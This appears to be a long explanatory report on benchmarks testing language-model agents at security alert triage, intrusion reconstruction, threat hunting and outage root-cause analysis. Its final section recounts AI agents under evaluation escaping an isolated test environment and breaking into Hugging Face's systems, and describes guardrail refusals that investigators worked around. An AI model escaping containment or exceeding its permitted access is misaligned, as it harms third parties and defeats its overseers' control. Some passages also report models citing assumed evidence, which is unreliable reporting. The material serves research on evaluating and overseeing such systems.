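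A combination of five simple measures did better, averaging 92% across eight sets of alerts. The measures included how many alerts a machine had raised within a minute and how many different rules had fired within an hour. In one set, 51 of 1,819 alerts were attacks, and an analyst who read only the top tenth of the ranking would have seen 50 of them. The best version has to wait about half an hour for later alerts, but an ordinary desktop computer can score 413 alerts a second. Uetz and colleagues argue that any method using a language model should have to beat this kind of ranking to justify its cost.

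### Why rare attacks hide missed ones

Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in ALERT-BENCH, but they are far rarer in practice. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois between 2018 and 2022. About 0.01% were related to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were correct matches with an innocent explanation, such as an outdated program that the centre had decided to keep.

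When attacks are this rare, a system can miss many of them and still have an excellent record on the alerts it closes. Suppose 10 of 10,000 alerts are attacks, and a system escalates six of them, misses four and raises no false alarms. It closes 9,994 alerts, of which 9,990 are harmless:

share of closed alerts that are harmless = 9,990 / (9,990 + 4) ≈ 99.96%

The system missed 40% of the attacks, about the same rate as Direct-Prompt. With 100 more false alarms, the figure would still be 99.96%. A system that closed all 10,000 alerts unread would score 99.90%, only 0.06 percentage points below one that catches most attacks.

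Tsegai and colleagues report that 99.3% of the alerts AIDA closed were harmless. That is a good result when 18% of alerts are attacks, but in the example with 10 attacks, the same percentage would be worse than the result of closing every alert.

Rarity has the opposite effect on escalated alerts, as Axelsson (2000) showed in a paper on intrusion detection. The paper uses the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives far outnumber real cases.

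The same thing would happen to AIDA. It raised false alarms on 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or about 1.2%, and 95% of the alerts it escalated were real attacks. If its error rates stayed the same with 10 attacks among 10,000 alerts, it would catch nearly all 10 but also escalate about 117 harmless alerts. Only about 8% of the escalated alerts would be attacks. That may be acceptable, since reading 127 alerts is much less work than reading 10,000. But analysts who see a dozen false alarms for every real attack may start closing alerts too quickly.

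The supercomputing centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day. Running AIDA on all of them, at 11 cents each, would cost roughly $2,600 to $14,600 a day, so a SOC would probably want a cheaper method to remove the obvious cases first.

To measure how many attacks the system misses, the SOC has to check some of the alerts that the system closed, and a small random sample won't be enough. In the example where the system misses four of the 10 attacks, an analyst who reviewed 100 random closed alerts would have about a 96% chance of finding none of the four.

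## Reconstructing an intrusion from raw logs

Triage ends with a decision about one alert. If the furniture maker's analyst had escalated the 02:14 login, someone would still have had to trace the intrusion from the VPN log to the file-transfer server, the backup account and the upload.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM agents can follow such a trail. It used the logs of Alpine Ski House, a fictional company set up in Microsoft's Azure cloud to demonstrate security products. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells the SIEM that collected the logs.

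### 57 tables and a known answer

The researchers staged eight attacks on the company, each copied from a real one, including a ransomware campaign and an email fraud. The logs fill 57 tables, each with 8 to 139 columns, and cover sign-ins, emails, programs running on each computer, network traffic, cloud activity and security alerts. Each attack has its own database, usually with tens or hundreds of thousands of rows.

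The agent searches the database in SQL, the standard language for database queries, and has 25 turns to find an answer. Nobody tells it which columns the tables contain, so it has to look them up.

A test like this needs questions with definite answers. When Wu and colleagues asked a language model to read an incident and write questions, many were generic, and some had no clear answer. They therefore built an investigation graph for each attack. Each point in the graph is either an alert or an entity, such as an account, machine or network address, and a line joins each alert to every entity it mentions. At the furniture maker, the alert for the 02:14 login would have lines to Ana's account and to the outside address.

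A program builds each question from two alerts. The agent gets the first alert and two of its entities as background, and the answer is an entity attached to the second alert. Where possible, the program picks entities far from the other alert, so that the agent has to follow several links. A language model then puts the question into words. This produced 7,542 questions, and 589 of them form the test. The questions can't cover activity that raised no alert, which may include much of what an intruder does.

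A right answer scores 1. If the answer is wrong, the agent can still earn partial credit for including facts from earlier steps of the reference solution. The last step before the answer is worth 0.4, and each step before that is worth 0.4 times as much as the one after it:

partial credit = Σ 0.4ᵏ, summed over the steps found, where k is the number of places before the end

If the solution has four steps and the agent names the wrong account but includes the facts from steps two and three, it scores 0.16 + 0.4 = 0.56. An agent that runs out of turns without submitting anything scores zero. An average of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean 60% of the answers were right.

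GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 163 verdicts they checked. But the rules were generous: an answer that named two accounts counted as right if one of them was, because security experts thought narrowing the search to two was already useful.

### One question in sixteen turns

Wu and colleagues publish a complete run by GPT-4o. The question describes a sign-in from an anonymous network address at 11:01:27 on 17 July 2024, and the model has to find the SID (Windows' internal identifier for an account) of the account involved in a suspicious inbox rule. Intruders create such rules to hide messages from the mailbox's owner.

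1. GPT-4o listed the tables and searched the sign-in log, but the query failed because it had guessed a column name. It looked up the right name.
2. A search for the exact second found nothing, so it searched the whole day and found the user's ID.
3. It used the ID to search the email logs and found the identifier of one message.
4. It searched the alert evidence for that message and found an alert.
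5. It looked up the accounts listed under that alert and submitted the SID it found there.

The reference solution needs only two steps, finding the user's ID and using it to look up the SID. GPT-4o took more steps but still got the right answer. It also recovered from an empty search, which GPT-4.1 often failed to do when triaging alerts.

However, GPT-4o never looked up the inbox rule. The alert in step 4 was about a click on a malicious link, and GPT-4o stated without checking that the SID belonged to the account involved in the rule. This was true because the same account was involved in both events. If the rule had been in a colleague's mailbox, the same steps would have led to an equally confident wrong answer. The benchmark gives full marks for a matching SID, regardless of how the model reached it.

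### Scores from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5

| Model | Released | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.293 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.338 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 0.368 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.456 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0.582 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.606 |

The best score doubled in a year and a half. The paper tests no models newer than November 2025, but the trend suggests that models from late 2026 would score higher.

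Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the database to see what GPT-4o was relying on. These runs allowed 15 turns instead of 25, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the table. GPT-4o scored 0.260 with all the logs, 0.213 without the alert tables, and 0.459 with only the alert tables. Part of the gain from using only the alert tables comes from the test's design, since every answer is an entity in some alert. But the gain also suggests that the raw logs distracted the agent more than they helped it.

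Searching all 44 days of logs instead of only the logs from one attack lowered the score only slightly, to 0.248. The questions usually include a time, which narrows the search. An analyst who doesn't know when the intruder arrived would have a much harder search.

GPT-4o's score rose from 0.354 with solved examples in its prompt to 0.563 when it could try each question up to three times and keep its best result. But the retries relied on feedback from the benchmark about whether an attempt had succeeded, which nobody can provide in a real investigation. Even though GPT-4o could often find the answer, a team would still need a way to recognise which attempt was right.

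### Recovering the whole chain

A question about one account tests only part of an investigation. In *DiagChain* (August 2026), Liu, Han and colleagues asked agents to list everything the attacker did, in order, with the records that support each step.

The 69 scenarios come from 23 recorded attacks or days of attack activity: all eight incidents from ExCyTIn-Bench, 13 attacks on Linux systems, and two days of a simulated Windows intrusion in the style of APT29, a Russian spying group. Each recording comes in three versions. The clean version contains only records of the attack, the noisy version adds unrelated activity, and the raw version covers a wider part of the original log. The scenarios have 849 steps in total, and the longest chain has 68.

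The agent searches the records for up to 15 turns and updates a draft of the chain as it goes. Liu and colleagues then assign each step of the true chain to the first stage at which the agent failed:

| Model | Never found the evidence | Found it but left it out | Used only part of it | Put the step in the wrong order | No failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 6% | 9% | 31% | 40% |
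| GLM-5.2, with extended reasoning | 17% | 10% | 5% | 41% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33% | 2% | 4% | 36% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28% | 12% | 8% | 33% | 20% |
| Qwen3 32B | 22% | 39% | 9% | 13% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20% | 44% | 7% | 18% | 12% |

For the four stronger configurations, the most common failure was putting events in the wrong order. The two weaker models often had the right record available but left it out of the chain.

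The benchmark scores which records a step cites, not how the agent describes them, so it does not directly measure interpretation. An agent could cite the right record, misunderstand it completely and still have the step counted as correct.

Better software around the model reduced some of these failures. In a smaller test on 12 scenarios, GLM-5.2 with only a search tool left out 31% of the relevant evidence it had found. It left out 5% when it also had to maintain a draft chain and a program checked that each step had support. The share of step pairs in the right order rose from 76% to 94%. The agent found slightly less evidence, perhaps because it spent some of its turns on revision.

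### How serious are the ordering errors?

The share of misordered steps overstates the ordering problem. In the clean version of the email fraud at Alpine Ski House, GPT-5.5 found all nine records and cited each once. Its only mistake was to move a password spray (an attack that tries common passwords on many accounts) from fifth place to third, ahead of two suspicious sign-ins. Three of the nine steps counted as misordered, although 34 of the 36 possible pairs of steps were in the right order.

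The effect is larger in long chains, where one misplaced step can be out of order with dozens of others. In chains of 16 or more steps, GPT-5.5 put an average of 90% to 97% of pairs in the right order, depending on the version, but ordering was the first failure for 38% of the steps.

Even one such mistake can matter, though. GPT-5.5's account of the email fraud puts the password spray before the suspicious sign-ins, which is the usual order because attackers normally guess a password before they log in with it. In the recorded order, the sign-ins came first, so the intruder may already have had a password, perhaps from the malicious link that somebody had clicked earlier. An investigator who followed GPT-5.5's account might blame weak passwords and overlook the email. But the recorded order could also be misleading if the alert for the password spray went off late.

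### Noise and chain length

The next table combines Liu and colleagues' counts for all six configurations.

| Scenarios | Never found the evidence | Wrong order | No failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12% | 34% | 26% |
| Noisy | 24% | 26% | 23% |
| Raw | 31% | 26% | 21% |
| 2 to 5 steps | 15% | 3% | 44% |
| 6 to 15 steps | 13% | 18% | 47% |
| 16 or more steps | 26% | 36% | 13% |

Noise mainly made evidence harder to find. It had less effect on the share of steps without a failure, which for GPT-5.5 was 38% in the clean scenarios and 39% in the raw ones. Ordering errors became less common with more noise, probably because a step with missing evidence has already failed before its order is checked.

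The drop for long chains is much larger, but length may not be the only cause. Nearly all the short chains come from the Linux attacks, while most of the long ones come from Alpine Ski House. The two sources also define a step differently, as an action by the attacker in the Linux attacks and as an alert in the Alpine Ski House incidents.

Even the raw scenarios are far smaller than a company's logs. The average scenario across all three versions has 186 records, and Liu and colleagues chose the raw records that came from around the time of the attack or matched its details. An agent working from the furniture maker's full logs would first have to find the right week.

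### Hunting without an alert

Threat hunting means searching for intruders when no alert has pointed to them. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested this for Simbian, a company that sells AI agents to SOCs. Each agent got a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records containing recordings of real attack techniques, and had to flag the exact time of every malicious event with no questions to guide it.

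Chona and colleagues tested five models on 26 simulated campaigns. Claude Opus 4.6 did best but correctly flagged only 3.8% of the malicious events on average, and no model found all of them in any run. To pass, a model had to find at least half the malicious events for every ATT&CK tactic, which the researchers call the minimum for letting it work unsupervised in a security operations center. Opus reached 50% on five of 13 tactics, and the other four models didn't reach it on any.

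Press accounts make the result look much closer than it was. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* reports that Opus averaged "46% success" and needed 50% to pass, which implies that it missed by four percentage points. The 46% comes from Simbian's press release, where it is the average share of evidence found per tactic. The pass mark applies to each tactic separately, so an average above 50% wouldn't guarantee a pass.

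Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports 46% coverage and 4.49% of malicious events for Opus. Its figures come from a larger set of tests with 11 models, which probably explains why the 4.49% differs from the paper's 3.8%.

An average over tactics can be far higher than the share of all events, because some tactics leave many more records than others. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 events for one tactic and 10 for another, and a model finds 20 of the first and 9 of the second:

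- average per tactic: (2% + 90%) / 2 = 46%
- share of all events: 29 / 1,010 ≈ 2.9%

Neither number measures whether an analyst would have caught the intruder. Flagging 29 of 1,010 events might be enough if an analyst follows them up, but missing an entire tactic could leave a back door in place. The low score is still a serious problem for an agent that works alone.

The benchmark also lacks an important comparison with a program that just runs Sigma rules, which describe suspicious log records in a public format. The benchmark uses these rules to help decide which events are malicious, so such a program would presumably find most of those events at almost no cost. Similarly, two simple rules beat every agent in the triage test. Black Hat MEA reports an average cost of $17.98 for a run with Opus.

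Simbian has a commercial reason to show that language models fail without additional software, because it sells such software. It says its own system reaches 95% accuracy at customers' sites, but its press release gives no score for that system on this benchmark.

### Stopping too soon

Unlike an attacker, who usually knows when a break-in has worked, a defender rarely knows how many malicious events there are, so an agent has to decide when it has searched enough. Each run in Simbian's test allowed 50 searches, but Black Hat MEA notes that some models treated the investigation as finished and stopped earlier.

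In ExCyTIn-Bench, small models such as GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano submitted answers more readily than stronger ones but were wrong more often. o4-mini submitted less often and scored much better. It also benefited most from extra turns, scoring about 0.07 with five and 0.37 with 25. The models tested made most of their gains before the fifteenth turn.

DiagChain doesn't count early stopping separately, but some of the submitted chains were clearly incomplete. Llama 4 Scout submitted three steps for each of the three versions of the 68-step attack, and GPT-5.5 submitted 43 and 44 steps for two of the versions. In tests of different turn limits, GLM-5.2 averaged only 3.3 searches per scenario, even with 15 turns available. This may be partly because the software ended a run after three turns without new evidence.

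Raising GLM-5.2's limit from 15 turns to 25 gave mixed results. It found evidence for 82% of the steps, up from 74%, but the share of pairs in the right order fell from 94% to 89%, and it used 40% more tokens. A higher limit also can't help an agent that declares its investigation finished before using all its turns.

An agent can easily stop investigating once it has a plausible explanation. At the furniture maker, it might find the unpatched flaw in the file-transfer server and never investigate how the intruder had reached the server.

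### Six links at 90% each

To trace the upload back to the phishing email, the furniture maker's investigators have to establish six things:

1. The upload came from the file-transfer server.
2. The intruder read the files through the backup account.
3. The password for that account came from the server's settings file.
4. The intruder connected to the server from a particular internal address.
5. The VPN had assigned that address to Ana's account.
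6. The intruder got Ana's password from Monday's email.

Suppose an agent gets each link right 90% of the time, and an error in one link has no effect on the others. The chance that the whole chain is right is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

An agent that is usually right about each link would therefore get the whole chain wrong almost half the time. To get the whole chain right 90% of the time, it would need to be right about each link 98.3% of the time.

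Errors in real investigations are often connected. For example, if the agent misreads the time zone of the VPN log, it may get several links wrong at once. When errors cluster like this, more chains are completely right. If all the errors fall in the same cases, 90% of the chains are completely right and every link in the rest is wrong. If no case has more than one error, only 40% of the chains are completely right.

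An investigation succeeds more than 53% of the time when the agent can see and correct its mistakes. For example, the database immediately rejected GPT-4o's wrong column name. If the agent corrects half of its errors, it gets each link right 95% of the time and the whole chain right 74%.

A second route to the same fact also helps, which may be why scores in ExCyTIn-Bench didn't fall steadily as the paths grew longer. Models averaged 0.35 on questions with one link, 0.25 with three, 0.24 with five and 0.33 with seven. Wu and colleagues suspect that some of the longest questions had shortcuts that the graph didn't show. Only 31 questions had seven links, so the rise could also be due to chance.

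Missing records make errors more likely. The file-transfer server's logs of the intrusion are gone, so the team may have to guess which address the intruder connected from. If it has only a 50% chance of guessing correctly, its chance of getting the whole chain right falls to 30%. Intruders can also delete or alter records, and they may still be active during the investigation.

The consequences depend on which link the team gets wrong. A team that works out that the intruder used Ana's account will reset her password even if it doesn't know how the intruder got it. But if the team matches the VPN address to the wrong employee, it will reset that person's password and leave Ana's working.

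## Finding the root cause of cloud failures

Engineers who run large websites do similar work to the furniture maker's investigators, though usually no attacker is involved. A modern website consists of many small programs called microservices, each with one job, such as tracking stock or keeping the shopping basket. If the stock program stops responding, the basket fails next, and the customer sees an error at the checkout, two steps from the fault. An engineer then has to work back from the error using logs, metrics (measurements such as memory use) and traces (records of which program called which).

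Investigators trace symptoms back through connected systems in both outages and intrusions, so tests on outages show how well models handle this kind of reasoning. The answers are often easier to mark than in intrusion tests because researchers can cause the fault themselves. The main difference is that an intruder may try to mislead investigators by deleting logs, changing timestamps or planting traces that point to somebody else. A good score on outages therefore doesn't show that a model can cope with deception.

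### Six open models and 300 faults

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on two systems. MicroSS has 24 components and five types of fault. Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop, has 60 components and 15 types of fault. The models, all from 2024 or 2025, were Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 3 4B and 32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Command R+ and a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers chose open models because companies can run them without sending telemetry outside the company.

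The task was simpler than a real outage. Software had already turned the raw telemetry into alerts, and each case had only one fault. The model had to give three ranked hypotheses, each naming the faulty component, the type of fault and the path by which the trouble had spread. It worked in one of three ways:

- Straight-Shot: it received all the alerts and a map of the system, and answered at once.
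- ReAct, as in the triage test: it looked up components and connections one at a time.
- Plan-and-Execute: it wrote a plan first, then carried it out and revised it.

Qwen 3 32B most often got both the component and the type of fault right. The table shows how often its first hypothesis was correct.

| System | Procedure | Component | Type of fault | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroSS | Straight-Shot | 36% | 42% | 31% |
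| MicroSS | ReAct | 35% | 41% | 29% |
| MicroSS | Plan-and-Execute | 29% | 38% | 24% |
| MicroSS | Random guessing | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Online Boutique | Straight-Shot | 7% | 8% | 1.9% |
| Online Boutique | ReAct | 10% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Online Boutique | Plan-and-Execute | 9% | 8% | 2.4% |
| Online Boutique | Random guessing | 2% | 7% | 0.1% |

The best of the six models barely beat guessing when identifying the type of fault on Online Boutique. Counting all three hypotheses raised its best scores for both together to 36% on MicroSS and 8.8% on Online Boutique.

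Letting the models investigate step by step made little difference to the stronger ones, but the smallest, Qwen 3 4B, ended 87% of its Plan-and-Execute runs with an error, such as exceeding the step limit. The kind of evidence mattered more. Most models were 7 to 15 percentage points worse at naming the faulty component without metrics, but models often did better without traces. There were many trace alerts, and the models focused on which program had called which and ignored other connections, such as which programs shared a machine. GPT-4o similarly scored higher at Alpine Ski House with only the alert tables than with all the logs.

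### Where the reasoning went wrong

Riddell and colleagues read 170 outputs to draw up a list of 16 reasoning failures, and GPT-5 then looked for them in 3,073 runs. The average run contained about five. Four were most clearly linked to wrong answers:

- Anchoring: the model settles on high memory use early and never considers the network or the disk, despite relevant alerts.
- Arbitrary choice of evidence: it investigates the second copy of the login program, although the first copy had the same alerts earlier.
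- Failure to update: it assumes that a program runs on host 4, looks it up and finds host 2, but still blames host 4 in its answer.
- Repetition: it starts turn after turn with the same plan and makes no progress.

When GPT-5 found one of these four failures, the model was at least 45% less likely to be right than when it didn't. The failures may not have caused the wrong answers, because a fault that is hard to diagnose could lead to both. GPT-5's instructions also suggest that it could see the correct answer, which may have made it more critical of wrong ones.

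Other failures on the list would be just as harmful in a security investigation. In one example, a web program logged an error in another program, and the model blamed the web program. In another, the model blamed a routine save that started at 12:20 for trouble that began at 12:15. Some models wrote that they couldn't call a tool, assumed what the log would show, and then cited that assumption as evidence.

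The paper does not measure how often a right answer rested on faulty reasoning. Its labels can't show this, because each run has three hypotheses and a flaw in the third may accompany a sound first one. But its scores do give a minimum for one kind of flaw. Under ReAct on MicroSS, Qwen 3 32B's first hypothesis named the right component in 35% of runs, but its path existed on the system map in only 11%:

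right component with an invalid path ≥ 35% − 11% = 24% of runs

So at least two thirds of its right answers about the component came with a path that didn't exist. Some of these paths may have been shorthand that skipped a step. Llama 3.3's paths were valid 62% of the time, but a path counted as valid if its connections existed, even if the failure hadn't spread along them.

### Guessing the cause from an incident report

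Riddell and colleagues gave their models alerts and a way to learn how the system fits together. In *CloudIR-Bench*, published in October, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) gave theirs only a written description of each outage. They collected 950 public outage reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, and removed the sentences that revealed the cause. GPT-4.1 summarized the rest, and eight models, up to GPT-5.2, had to name the cause from these summaries.

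The researchers checked 375 answers by hand, 125 each from GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1. Only 99 were right (26.4%), with almost no difference between the models. Of those 99, seven were precise, 90 lacked details and two contained factual errors. Among the 276 wrong answers, 84 contained made-up facts, 73 had faulty logic and 16 were refusals to name a cause. The largest group, 103, had some other error that the paper doesn't explain.

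On 18 July 2022, a configuration change to a load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among machines, made Google's file upload service inaccessible. For five and a half hours, customers could not attach files to their support requests. The model answered that file uploads had failed, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". It named the affected component but missed the configuration change. The fix included reversing that change, but an engineer who believed the model might have spent hours examining a healthy database instead.

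However, the summary given to the model didn't mention a load balancer. An experienced engineer with only that summary would probably have missed the cause too, though the study didn't compare the models with people. The sensible answer was that the summary contained too little evidence, but the benchmark counts that as wrong. The 26.4% therefore reflects guessing from thin evidence more than investigating. The models also rarely answered that the evidence was too thin, doing so in only 16 of the 375 answers.

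### Why shared words can reward the wrong cause

Tran and colleagues also scored the answers automatically, by comparing their wording with the engineers' own explanations. Suppose the furniture maker's official explanation is: "An intruder copied the contracts after logging in with a stolen password." Two models offer these answers:

- Wrong: "An intruder copied the contracts after breaking in through a software flaw."
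- Right: "Somebody used Ana's login details to take customer files."

One of the measures, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. The wrong answer shares eight of its 12 words with the official explanation, which also has 12. Precision and recall are both 8/12, so F1 is 0.67. The right answer shares no words and scores zero.

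Explanations of outages often take the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause. The incident summary already gives the model A, so the model can get most of the marks by repeating it. This is why the answer about file uploads scored well.

BERTScore, another measure, compares the meanings of words, so it would give the second answer some credit. It would still rate the first one highly because most of the sentence is identical. It hardly separated the models. For the answers they were most confident in, every average fell between 77 and 83 out of 100, even though about three quarters of the answers checked by hand were wrong. GPT-5.2 scored slightly below the older GPT-4.1 on reports from all five cloud systems. That could be due to its phrasing rather than worse diagnoses, and nobody checked its answers by hand.

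### Three questions for a reviewer

Someone reviewing a root cause analysis has to ask three separate questions:

1. Is the symptom right?
2. Is the cause right?
3. Does the evidence support the link between them?

The answer about file uploads passes the first question but fails the second. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), answers often passed the first two and failed the third. The benchmark has 754 faults in two demonstration systems, and it tested 11 models, including GPT-5. For each fault, it lists the facts that an investigator must establish to justify the conclusion, and allows for different ways of finding them.

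In one case, a currency program received no traffic because the routing rule sent requests only to copies with two particular labels, and the running copies lacked one of them. To prove this, an agent has to establish that no copy is available for traffic, which labels the rule requires, and which labels the copies have. Wang and colleagues describe an investigation in which the agent gives the correct diagnosis after establishing only the first two facts, without checking the copies' labels. It could have found the same two facts if the copies had had the right labels but failed to start.

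The table shows how often answers and evidence went together on Online Boutique. Some of the figures are calculated from the published ones.

| Result | GPT-5 | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, complete evidence | 35% | 33% |
| Right answer, incomplete evidence | 33% | 9% |
| Wrong answer, complete evidence | 4% | 22% |
| Wrong answer, incomplete evidence | 28% | 36% |

Nearly half of GPT-5's right answers lacked complete evidence. Qwen3 14B, by contrast, often collected every necessary fact and then drew the wrong conclusion. A reviewer who checks only that the agent opened the right records would miss those wrong conclusions.

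Incomplete evidence could also mean that the researchers had overlooked a valid route to the answer, so they read 100 of these investigations by GPT-5 and two other models. In 73, the agent stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source. In 22, it guessed between causes that its evidence couldn't distinguish. The other five reached the answer by a valid route that the researchers had missed. The agents also chose from supplied lists of components and fault types, which makes a lucky guess easier than it would be in a real outage.

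At the furniture maker, the third question matters most for the file-transfer server. The missing fix shows that an intruder could have taken control through the known flaw, but not that this one did. The log that might have shown what happened is gone. In a security case, the reviewer also has to ask whether the intruder could have altered the evidence.

### How far newer models have improved

The best-known test in this field is *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which has 335 failures from three business systems and more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry. Riddell and colleagues took their Online Boutique cases from it. A model gets a point only if every part of its answer is correct. The best model in the original test, Claude 3.5, solved about 11% of the failures, even with an agent designed for the task. The benchmark tracker LLM Stats lists Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, at 34.9%.

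*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) sorts the failures of five models on all of OpenRCA into 12 types. The most common types appeared in both weaker and stronger models, and better prompts alone didn't remove them. OpenRCA's successor, OpenRCA 2.0, checks the reasoning as well as the answer. According to *DataTrace* (2026), this showed that many correct answers weren't properly grounded in the evidence.

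The newest models do much better at locating a fault. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws 90 cases from eight public collections, including 14 from OpenRCA and 12 from OpenRCA 2.0. The table shows how often each model's first answer named the right component when the model ran in Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, which lets models write their own analysis programs.

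| Method | First answer right |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Codex | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna in Codex | 68.9% |
| NSigma, a statistical method without a language model | 38.9% |
| Random guessing | 5.5% |

The stronger models also scored more consistently. Over three runs in Codex, Luna's score ranged from 62% to 76%, while Sol's stayed between 86.7% and 87.8%. Giving Sol more time to reason raised its score by only about two points. Bi and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

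These scores can't be compared directly with the 34.9% on OpenRCA. The models had to name only the faulty component, while many OpenRCA cases also require the type of fault or the time it began. Bi and colleagues also told the models when the incident had happened. They excluded cases with several faults, missing data or no visible evidence of the fault, keeping 348 of the 542 they screened. These exclusions make the test fairer, but real outages can have any of these problems.

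Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) warn in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* that an average can also hide weak spots. In 17 of the 90 cases, the telemetry included logs, metrics, traces and system events. Codex averaged 70.6% on these with the mid-priced models, and an older agent with a fixed procedure did equally well.

Models did much worse on *ORCA-Bench*, which Traversal built with researchers from Cornell Tech and Columbia University. It has 1,079 incidents and 50 gigabytes of telemetry from a system of 19 microservices. The best models identified the root cause only 25% of the time and gave an implausible cause in up to 40% of incidents. Traversal sells AI for this kind of work, so it benefits if general-purpose models look inadequate. The tasks may also be harder, since agents start without a clear place to look. The gap between 25% and 87% is a good reason for a security team to test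 a model on its own past cases.

One of Bi and colleagues' cases shows that newer agents can trace a failure to a program that recorded no errors. A faulty setting had cut off a shop's stock program, so the basket program's calls to it failed. The only sign in the stock program was a fall in requests, from about 1,450 a minute to none. Luna, the weakest of the GPT models tested, searched the logs, found that the basket program's connections had been refused, and correctly identified the stock program as the source of the failure.

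Two older agents running on the same model blamed the basket. One followed a procedure that didn't include opening the logs. The other traced the chain of calls and examined only requests that had arrived, so it couldn't notice a program that had stopped receiving them. NSigma also missed the fault because it gives high scores only to measurements that rise.

The decisive record was in the basket program's log. An intruder who controlled the stock program could have deleted that program's logs, but records of the refused connections would have remained in the basket program's log. For the same reason, the furniture maker can learn something about the file-transfer server from the VPN and firewall logs, even though the server's own logs are gone.

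## Investigating the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Most of the tests so far used staged attacks or closed cases. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to use language models to investigate a new break-in to its own systems.

The intruders were AI agents too. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of their safeguards so that the results would show their full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face knew none of this when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

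### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face uses a language model to triage its security telemetry, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with connecting the signals that revealed the intrusion. That is a success for LLM triage, but it doesn't show how reliable the system is, because Hugging Face doesn't say how many harmless alerts the model escalated or how many signs of the attack it had dismissed earlier.

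Hugging Face's later account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), is less flattering. The company published this detailed timeline on 27 July. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, several security tools, including the SIEM, produced signals during the attack, but the alerts didn't get the priority they deserved, so the signals weren't combined into a single picture while the attack was under way.

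The two accounts are compatible if the system connected the signals late. The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines on Saturday 11 July. OpenAI says they went from one machine to administrator access on several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face cut them off on Monday. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

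### Why the commercial models refused

Hugging Face first sent its logs to leading commercial models, which run on their providers' machines. The analysis required large amounts of real attack commands and code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face's first disclosure doesn't name the models, but noze and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, identify them as Claude Opus and Fable.

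A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Providers often put classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous content, around a model. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* reports that Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted system for cyber work. The difference is that Fable has classifiers for cybersecurity and several other sensitive subjects.

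Such a request is hard to judge from its text. The furniture maker's analyst might find an unknown program on the file-transfer server and ask a model how it works, but an intruder who wants to improve the program could send the same code and question. Adding "I work in security" doesn't help much, because the intruder can write that too.

Even investigators working at OpenAI's offices had this problem. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' side of the incident for the evaluation group METR, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' records, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers interfered until OpenAI gave them a version without classifiers. A provider can therefore remove the classifiers for users it knows, but Hugging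 Face had no such arrangement during its investigation.

### Running GLM 5.2 in-house

Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model because its developer publishes the parameters. Hugging Face ran a compressed version on its own machines, so no provider could block its requests. This also kept the attack data inside the company, which matters during an incident because some of the credentials in the data (passwords and access keys) may still work.

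The difficulty of switching to an open-weight model is harder to see in this case because Hugging Face is unusual. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, points out that hosting such models is Hugging Face's business. Most security teams would have to buy chips, which can take months, and find people who can run a model on them. Cisco Talos writes that the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face's disclosure mentions the failed attempt but no delay, so the length of any delay is unknown.

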